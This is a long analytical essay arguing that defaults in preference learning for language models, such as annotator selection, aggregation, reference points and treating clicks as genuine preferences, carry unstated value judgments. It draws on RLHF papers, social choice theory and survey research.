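# The illusion of neutral defaults in learning human preferences

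## How preference learning works and what a neutral default would be

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when they cannot write down exactly what they want. Nobody has a formula for a tactful email, for example, but most people can read two drafts and say which they would rather send. For language models, the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely used around 2022. Companies still collect data for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training material, and Google (2026) includes it in a later summary of what goes into Gemini.

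A developer who trains a model this way faces many practical questions, from whom to hire as judges to what to do with last year's judgments. For many of these questions, nobody makes a deliberate choice, and the option that takes effect is the default. The developer can then describe the result as following the data. Sometimes that description is fair. At other times the default takes the place of a value judgment, which is a decision about who counts or what matters that needs a reason and that facts alone cannot settle. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the method works.

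### From two answers to a trained model

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, compare two answers a language model could give a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One suggests a polite apology, a short explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors "have to deal with it". Zeng and colleagues write that the first answer is clearly better because it fits human values of politeness and professionalism. Most people would probably agree, but someone who finds the apology servile would not, and it matters a good deal what happens to that person's vote.

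In RLHF, people called annotators judge a model's answers, and a developer uses their judgments to train it. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, across a wide range of prompts, as preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

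Next comes the reward model. This is a second language model whose last layer produces a single number, a score for any answer to any prompt. The developer fits it so that the scores predict the annotators' choices, and the link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as canonical. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

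$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to lower its average penalty over the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If an annotator chose the apology when its score was one point higher, the penalty is 0.31; if its score was one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose the apology, the fitted gap is about 1.

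Psychologists used formulas of this kind to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart, and economists used them for choices between car, bus and train. Zeng and colleagues give the standard derivation, in which a person perceives each option's true value plus some random error and picks the option that seems higher. This derivation treats a 73–27 split as one person's choices varying because of random error. The same split could equally come from 73 people who would always choose the apology and 27 who never would, and the formula would give the same scores.

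In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. No annotator needs to look at these answers. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage, so the training was guided only by what the reward model had learned from 40 people's choices. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but they need the same records of people's preferences.

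### Where the defaults enter

Developers must decide how to select annotators, what to tell them, how to check their work and how to combine their answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, went through the landmark papers and found that the reasons they give for these decisions are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". The email example runs into a default at seven points at least:

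- Whom the developer asks. The easy course is to take the workers a labelling firm can supply.
- Which answers the annotators see. If the model never drafts a reply that is both brief and courteous, nobody can vote for one.
- Which judgments the developer keeps, given that some are hasty, some contradict each other and some amount to a shrug.
- How the judgments combine. Pooling them all looks like the absence of a rule, though under common conditions it works as a voting rule called the Borda count.
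- How long a judgment lasts. An old one goes on counting in full until somebody removes it.
- What counts as no change. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI system did harm has to compare the outcome with something, and the present state of the world is the obvious candidate.
- What the finished model does when people disagree. It may give everyone the majority's answer, or ask, or offer both.

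Ouyang and colleagues were more open about this than most. They wrote that they had aligned their model to the contractors, to themselves, who wrote the instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used, without claiming that any of these were the right people. They also explained that they had collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons because more would have cost too much. Their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time (the match with the figure above is a coincidence), so a second contractor would have reversed roughly one recorded choice in four.

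### Three meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls a default neutral could mean that it has no effect on the result, that it treats all people or all options alike, or that it needs no justification. Arguments about defaults often shift from one of these meanings to another.

Political philosophers have long doubted that anything a state does could be neutral in its effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls thought such neutrality impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate, and he thought it futile to try to counteract this. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that inaction also takes a side. Likewise, a developer who keeps a labelling firm's usual workforce is not making a neutral choice, because a different group of people might have supplied different judgments.

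Equal treatment is a more modest ideal. For the political theorist Alan Patten, a state is neutral when its institutions and policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever their effects or anyone's intentions. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, defines equal treatment precisely. A rule is anonymous if swapping the people doesn't change the outcome, and neutral if the labels on the options make no difference. The RLHF formula ignores who made each judgment, so it treats judgments equally, but it treats annotators equally only if they all supply the same number. A contractor who labels 2,000 pairs has twenty times the influence of one who labels 100, and people outside the annotator pool have none. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that many machine-learning systems are already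 social choice mechanisms, though usually no one has examined them as such.

The claim that matters in practice is that a neutral default needs no justification. Developers who say they merely followed the data are asking to be excused from giving reasons. Equal treatment does not excuse them. A lottery for a donor kidney treats every patient alike, but the hospital still has to explain why it did not give the kidney to the sickest. Good intentions do not excuse them either, because a default can favour some people even though the developers who accept it seldom mean it to.

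### A test for value judgments

A default is a value judgment when another option fits the data equally well but leads to different behaviour, and we can choose between them only by deciding who counts or what matters.

Suppose that of the 100 annotators who judged the email, the 73 who chose the apology were teachers and the 27 who chose the blunt reply were students. If every judgment counts once, the model learns to recommend the apology. If each student's judgment counts three times, because students are the ones who will send such emails, the blunt reply wins by 81 to 73. The hundred records don't favour either weighting, so choosing between them requires a judgment about how much each group's view should count. Counting everyone once may well be the better choice, but it needs to be justified in the same way.

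The condition about fit is easy to misapply. A reward model tends to predict best the people whose choices trained it, so a good fit to those people doesn't justify having picked them. The condition about reasons excludes questions that more evidence would settle. For example, if annotators judge differently under two sets of instructions because one set confused them, a developer can find that out and rewrite the confusing set. Cost is harder to classify because it justifies only part of a choice. The expense of paying for a second opinion is a good reason to use one annotator per comparison, but not a reason to choose a particular annotator.

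Many defaults fail the test, including one in the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Zeng and colleagues note that, for this sort of reason, no single reward function fits preference data best until someone fixes a reference point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the example answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Any other constant would have fitted the data equally well, but it would not have changed which answers earn the most reward, so the second condition fails and the developer doesn't have to justify the choice. That would change if the developer used the scores differently. If the model declined a request whenever its best answer scored below zero, the choice of zero point would determine which requests get an answer, and the developer would have to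 justify it.

### Decisions that come before the data

The argument that some value judgments are unavoidable is older than RLHF for chatbots. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, accepted in 2017, examined proposals to have AI act on the combined ethical views of society. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, has a superintelligent system work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. Another, "bottom-up" ethics, has a machine learn morals from those around it, much as a child does. Baum suggests that these proposals appeal to designers partly because they can leave the ethics to society and not think about it themselves.

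Baum replies that society has no single combined view to supply. Any combined view depends on three earlier decisions: whose values count (standing), how the designer finds out what those values are (measurement), and how different people's values are combined into one (aggregation). In RLHF these correspond roughly to the annotator pool, the pairwise comparison and the pooled reward model. The choice of a baseline has no obvious place in this scheme.

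Even the choice of how to measure preferences involves a value judgement, as one of Baum's cases shows. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that learns from her behaviour will also drive fast, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build and fit their own data, and a designer could claim that either captures her true view. To choose between them, the designer has to decide whether her conduct or her considered opinion should govern. There is evidence that such gaps are large. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ran from −6% to infinity. Some of that spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it appeared to come from the method of measurement.

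Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a warning about aggregation. It learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Updating on every exchange in effect gave each message one vote, though nobody at Microsoft had chosen that rule. A pooled preference dataset also gives more influence to people who contribute more, but the effect is milder.

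Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls it circular to have the system work out the right standing, measurement and aggregation for itself, because those three decisions determine what society's values will turn out to be. A process can revise its own rules later, but only by using the rules it started with. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken, so a record of what they choose cannot by itself establish what an AI ought to do, and the question of whose record to use remains.

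The argument has limits, and Baum concedes some of them. Designers who write their own values into a machine also have to decide who counts, so it is hard to see why the argument should strengthen the case for building in designers' values, as Baum thinks it does. Consulting many people still reduces how much designers impose their own values, even if they choose whom to consult and how. These decisions also do not always matter. If every annotator picks the apology, any sensible way of combining their votes will select it, but the InstructGPT contractors disagreed on about a quarter of their comparisons.

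## Who gives the feedback

Developers usually use whatever annotators a labelling firm or a crowdsourcing site can supply. Whether these are the right people depends on what they are supposed to contribute, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

### Three roles for an annotator

Suppose a developer pays someone to judge whether a chatbot's joke about a funeral is offensive. The developer may already have a policy on such jokes but lack the time to apply it to fifty thousand of them. In that case, the annotator should answer as the developer would, a role that Coyne calls extension. If their answers differ, the annotator has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the annotator without hesitation.

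A developer that doesn't know whether the joke is offensive may want the annotator's answer as evidence. That evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is right, or about a community's beliefs, such as whether most people would find the joke offensive. Either way, the developer hired the annotators to learn something, so it has a reason to change its mind when they contradict it.

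Annotators with authority give the developer a reason to act whether or not their answer convinces anyone, much as a referendum can bind a government that campaigned against the result. A lone crowdworker has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group of annotators could have it if they were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by them. One objection is that the developer writes the instructions and pays the wages, so the annotators can hardly have power over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then let those agencies constrain them. This reply only helps developers that actually submit to the annotators, who have no authority over a company that can discard their annotations without explanation.

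The table shows what Coyne takes each role to require.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | See whether annotators agree with each other |
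| Evidence about a community | A cross-section of the community, or people who know it well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both checks, because disagreement is part of the answer |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both checks, because the group is setting the standard |

Developers often use the same checks whatever role the annotators have. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, names agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. These criteria suit a developer that wants facts or wants its own judgment extended, but not one that wants to know what the public thinks. If the public splits 60–40 on a joke, two people drawn at random will agree only 52% of the time. A developer that mistakes this disagreement for careless work will dismiss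 annotators even though they are a representative sample of the public.

Some combinations of roles are contradictory. A group has no independent authority if the developer picks members who agree with the developer, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they stray. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the annotators would have to aim at both the developer's opinion and the truth, which can differ. Coyne allows an exception when the developer itself wants to follow community standards, in which case it should hire people who know the community. Evidence and authority combine most easily. Coyne borrows the example of juries from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

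### Two pipelines from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired their InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. To screen candidates, they had them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared the results with the researchers' labels. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The cutoffs were soft, at 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but a candidate who regularly disagreed with the researchers was unlikely to get through.

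Coyne classes this as extension, quoting the researchers' remark that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". That reading slightly oversimplifies, since the researchers also named the contractors' own preferences. They also wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which is a request for evidence. Coyne calls this a minor case of self-defeat, meaning that one feature of a pipeline works against another. For example, a candidate who flagged a phrase because they knew it insulted a group the researchers knew little about would have lost marks on the agreement test.

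The instructions had a similar problem. They asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but annotators could interpret these terms by the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne expects such instructions to produce judgments based on different standards, and suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. The instructions were clear about which criteria took priority. Contractors had to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, and do the reverse in the final evaluations. The researchers chose these priorities, and would still have had to choose them if they had hired more contractors.

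The contractors did not obviously represent any larger population. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

Anthropic took the opposite approach to screening. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a diverse dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would match a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They did not select workers for agreement, and when they measured it afterwards, the workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That would be a poor result for a pipeline meant to extend the researchers' judgment. But Coyne classes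 this pipeline as evidence, and in that kind of pipeline a gap between workers and researchers may be what the researchers needed to learn about.

But when the researchers reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept the workers who held the most sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They recruited in the United States because data from international workers had looked worse in spot checks, though they say they did not study this systematically. They thus chose which countries had a say based on an informal impression of quality. Of the 28 "select" workers in their demographic table, 19 were white, one was Black and none was over 54.

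When Bai and colleagues asked their model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it cited American law and opinion polls. They attributed this to its training in English by US-based crowdworkers. That explanation is likely, but it rests on a single example, and the model's earlier training text could have produced the same answer.

Coyne also objects that the researchers diluted their workers' judgment by keeping in touch with them on Slack. Bai and colleagues describe the channel mainly as a way to deal with pay and problems, but they also used it to advise the select workers, so the workers' intuitions were not entirely their own. They told the workers, for example, that the model should be suitably humble and should contradict people who ask nonsense questions.

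Coyne worries most about misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its annotators does not match what it has them do. A company might say it defers to experts or representatives of the public while hiring people because they agree with it. The annotators then seem partly responsible for the model's harmful answers, although the company has kept control. Coyne compares this to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering.

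Any developer that claims to have simply followed the data runs this risk. The claim makes sense if the annotators supply evidence or hold authority, but in an extension pipeline it is circular because the developer's own judgments shaped the data. The two 2022 papers are not bad offenders, since both printed their recruitment rules and Ouyang and colleagues noted that their field uses the term "human preferences" loosely. The problem starts when someone refers to about 40 contractors, chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers, simply as "people".

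### How much the pool matters

An unusual pool of contractors might still teach a model much the same things as any other pool. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, on two groups' judgments of the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out contractors 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired unscreened contractors, who preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened ones did.

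The model had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. The results are weaker evidence about people who would never take such work, because the unscreened contractors came from the same suppliers as the 40. The comparison was also easy, since GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked, and people with very different values can agree that this is annoying.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people from each pool judged the same 10,461 pairs of answers. To avoid having to settle disagreements within a pool, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting cases where only one pool called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the people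 who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Some reversals would occur by chance even if the pools had identical tastes, so one reversal in eleven doesn't by itself show that their tastes differ. Suppose that on every answer pair, each person in either pool had an 80% chance of preferring answer A. Two crowdworkers or two experts would occasionally both pick B, so among the answer pairs on which each pool was unanimous, the pools would pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. To separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the individuals, one would need to know how often two pairs of crowdworkers reverse each other, which Jha doesn't report. Individuals certainly matter, since the two experts gave different verdicts on half of all the answer pairs.

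Jha's test of three language models as judges is better evidence that the pools differ. All three models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and such a consistent difference would be surprising if the pools were interchangeable. The cause is unclear, though Jha suggests, without being able to test it, that these models may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences.

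The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the same study. MultiPref compares six language models, and experts and crowdworkers ranked them in the same order. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Switching pools moved the MultiPref models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, and two models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would change position.

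A ranking of models averages over thousands of judgments, whereas a reward model learns from each one. Jha conjectures that disagreement between pools therefore carries over into reward models, but does not test this. The effect would depend largely on how much of the disagreement is a consistent difference in taste, since random reversals would largely cancel out over a big dataset. The 9.2% figure includes both kinds.

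Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied whose opinions trained reward models favour. Elle had seven open reward models score every option in 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, then converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population answering the survey. Elle compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall closeness depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation). The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompts that told a model to answer as a member of some group barely shifted its scores.

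Elle did not vary the annotators, so we can't tell whether they caused this pattern, and there are other possible explanations. Three of the seven models came from a single project, OpenAssistant, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure may also contribute, because a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to every option will come closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of who trained the model. Most of the data dates from 2024, and the models are older.

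*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from a much broader pool of people. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

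The same researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 other people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations. Some answers leaned towards religion and tradition, and others towards secular reasoning. Some stressed self-expression, and others economic and physical security. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of these values. Americans therefore don't share a single view that a pool of them could supply, so who is in the pool matters as well as which country they come from. But the researchers picked the answers to bring out such differences, so people probably disagree less about a model's ordinary answers.

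### What a better pool might not fix

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) doubt that hiring more people from a neglected group solves the problem. They had four small language models from Meta and Alibaba rate social media posts and comments for hate, violence and offensiveness. For the cases where a model gave a rating that no human annotator had given, they summarised how far the model was from the annotators. They then compared this profile with similar profiles of individual annotators in a dataset about offensive language.

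For each of the ten largest demographic groups in that dataset, Lai and colleagues calculated what share of its members were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. If group membership made no difference, the share would be 25%. With profiles built from three other datasets, the share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa (21–22%) and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania (28–29%). Yet the young African men were the largest group, with 169 members. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding annotators from a group is not enough to bring models closer to its views.

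That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. The four models weren't trained on these annotators, so the size of a group in the dataset could not have affected them. The gap is also modest, about 36 of the 169 men compared with 42 under an even spread. When the researchers built the profiles from the offensive-language dataset itself, the men's share ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

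Models of different sizes from two companies gave nearly the same results, so Lai and colleagues suspect the cause is pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone trains it on preferences. Such text contains little from sub-Saharan Africa. But all four models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already been through their makers' later training, and a practice common to both companies at that stage could have had the same effect. The method may also make models look more alike than they are, because it reduces each one to three numbers.

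If the hypothesis is right, it matters for preference learning because a reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. Annotators' choices adjust it, but on subjects they never judged, it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. A developer could therefore hire an excellent pool of annotators and still get a reward model that leans towards the views of whoever wrote most of the pretraining text. The choice of starting model would then affect whose views count, as the choice of annotators already does.

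### Representative of whom?

Many critics of current practice want annotator pools to be more representative, but the developer would still have to choose which population the pools should represent. Ouyang and colleagues list several groups with a stake in a model, including the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products and the wider public it affects. These groups have different interests. For example, Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which is seldom what those people want for themselves.

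Users have a good claim to give the feedback, since they know what they are trying to do and are most directly affected by the results. But current users are the people the product already suits. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI used requests from customers it had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. If the people giving feedback had mirrored those users, the model would have learned the preferences of the company's social circle. Choosing people who mirror the users also leaves out anyone who would use the system if it worked well in their language.

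Citizens are the natural choice if a developer wants its annotators to have authority, because Coyne's argument depends on annotators standing in for the public. But when a product is sold in many countries, someone has to decide how much weight each country gets. A pool drawn from Zhang and colleagues' five countries in proportion to population would be roughly two-thirds Indian. If each country counted equally, one annotator in five would be Indian. Both pools are representative, and a developer can't settle which to use by running a survey.

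A model affects many people who never use it, such as a professor who receives emails that students write with a chatbot, or members of a group that the chatbot insults. It seems fair to give them a say, but nobody has a list of them to sample from, and some are affected far more than others. As a partial answer, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority when a text mainly affects that minority.

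That suggestion gives up proportional representation, which is sometimes the right choice. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, whose makeup roughly matches the population's, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. If the aim is to find out what harms people, diversity matters more, since the people who suffer a harm are often the ones who can recognise it. A random draw of 40 people, about the size of the InstructGPT team, has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A developer looking for evidence of harm should therefore hire more people from small groups than their share of the population would suggest. A developer that wants its pool to have authority has to be more careful about doing this, because that authority depends on the pool resembling the public.

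A developer also has to decide which characteristics to match. Zhang and colleagues balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but they reserve the word "representative" for their YouGov survey, which also matched people on education and region. Even a well-matched pool includes only people willing to do the work. The law can also restrict matching. Ouyang and colleagues report that they could not lawfully hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups they felt able to judge for.

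An unrepresentative pool of annotators is sometimes acceptable. A company that wants its chatbot to be cheerful, or dry, can hire 40 people who share its taste, and Coyne thinks complaints about representation are misplaced when annotators only extend the developer's judgment. Coyne gives some weight to a company's interest in how its own product sounds, and notes that the company remains responsible. For questions about drug doses, a developer needs people who know about drugs, and their demographics matter much less. But Coyne thinks people with the authority to settle the matter should decide whether a chatbot takes a side in a political controversy, and the workers a labelling firm happens to use don't have that authority.

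## Which answers count as real preferences

Even with well-chosen annotators, a developer has to decide which of their clicks count as preferences. Some clicks reflect something the annotator cares about. Others are slips, guesses, or opinions that the annotator formed on reading the question and would not form again the next day. The usual default is to count every click as a preference and treat the odd ones as random error in the Bradley–Terry model. The data alone cannot justify this default, because identifying mistaken clicks from a record of what people do requires some further assumption.

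### What behaviour leaves open

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that watches a person act and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person by two things. A reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. A planner, $p$, turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation:

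$$p(R)=\pi$$

The system can observe $\pi$, but neither of the things that produced it.

If an annotator always picks the polite apology over the blunt reply in the email example, three very different explanations fit her choices equally well.

| Account of the annotator | Her score for the apology | Her score for the blunt reply | How she chooses | What an assistant should write for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
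| Rational, wants politeness | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | The apology |
| Anti-rational, wants bluntness | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | The blunt reply |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the apology whatever the scores | Either |

Mindermann and Armstrong construct these accounts for any policy. They also prove, in one line, that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. This can matter a great deal, because a result they cite shows that however the system acts, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

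Watching the annotator for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes the system starts with a full description of what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her reply is more behaviour, and someone who clicks the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite. In everyday life we get past this by assuming that people mostly mean what they say and go after what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them, and compare the problem to Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

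RLHF already contains a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model in effect assumes that annotators usually pick the answer they want and otherwise err at random. A developer could instead assume that they usually pick the answer they want least. The formula would fit the recorded choices equally well, but every score would change sign, and training would push the model toward the answers people rejected.

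Ordinary biases make it hard to decide which answers reflect real preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A formula that allows only for random error would treat that change as a difference in how much people valued the goods. We call it a mistake because we think the digits are irrelevant. Similarly, annotators who favour longer answers may value thoroughness or may be mistaking length for quality, and a developer who corrects for length has made a judgment about which it is.

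### Whether the simplest account is the right one

It sounds far-fetched that an annotator would carefully work against her own wishes. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor, and one might hope that it would rule out strange explanations like this one.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any account of a person has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The no-goal account takes that program and adds an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. The account in the table's first row adds a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program does, plus a short loop that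 finds the highest reward. Both are therefore close to the minimum length, and so is the anti-rational account. Even a realistic account and its opposite are almost equally simple, because adding one minus sign to the reward and another to the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely increases the length.

These steps can be proved if the programming language can express the operations briefly. The condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol. But Occam's razor favours the strange accounts only if a realistic account of human wants and biases is also much longer than the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that it is. They point out that a realistic account would have to specify many details, such as why irrelevant numbers have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree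 about which choices are rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments, and centuries of effort have not produced a simple way to separate wants from errors.

A good objection to the conjecture is that human behaviour is complicated, and its shortest description may include people's real wants and biases. The no-goal account would then have to contain the realistic one to reproduce the behaviour, and would be slightly longer. Showing that a realistic account is long doesn't support the conjecture, because the question is whether it is longer than the alternatives. The argument for the conjecture may also wrongly rule out simplicity as a guide in physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet most people think simplicity helps physicists find the real laws.

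Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a realistic account of a person must contain more information than her behaviour does. A realistic account specifies how far she falls short of her own goals in each situation, whereas the strange accounts make that shortfall zero everywhere or the same everywhere. Her behaviour alone doesn't contain these facts about bias. But this doesn't show that a realistic account needs a longer program. If the shortest program for her behaviour computes it from her wants and biases, the extra facts add no length.

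So the conjecture remains unproven, and Occam's razor may do better than Mindermann and Armstrong expect. The problem of the minus signs is harder to solve. An account and its opposite differ in length by only a few symbols, and a different choice of programming language could reverse which is shorter. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Being able to predict every experiment, including the ones nobody runs, would leave a physicist with little to worry about, but an assistant that could predict everything a person would do would still need to know which of those actions to help with.

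The choice of assumptions is still not arbitrary. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that a developer could use. But their result means that a developer who separates preferences from mistakes relies on such an assumption, even if no one has written it down.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, bring the problem down to individual ratings. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them, and they draw on some sixty years of survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call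 such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion but gave one anyway. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. A treatment with a 90% survival rate attracts different choices from one with a 10% mortality rate, for example, although the two are the same. (Views can also change for good over months, or adapt to what people think they can get, which is a different matter.)

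Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish genuine preferences from measurement artefacts, in which the annotator misread the task. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences. They admit that consistency checks don't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting are both consistent, but they are answering different questions.

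Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Ghafouri and colleagues counted it as an inconsistency when one person's ratings of two nearly identical items differed by 15 points or more.

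One analysis of PRISM found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of ratings, or 20%. It puts the median annotator's inconsistency rate at 56%, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%, and a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gives 55%. The larger set may include different answers to the same question, which people should score differently, so the 20% figure seems safer.

In PluriHarms the rate was 36%, or 240 of 673 pairs of ratings, but this overstates the problem. The ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers themselves judged one request more harmful than the other. An annotator who rated that request more than 15 points higher agreed with the researchers but was still counted as inconsistent. The researchers' breakdown implies that this happened in about 106 of the 240 cases.

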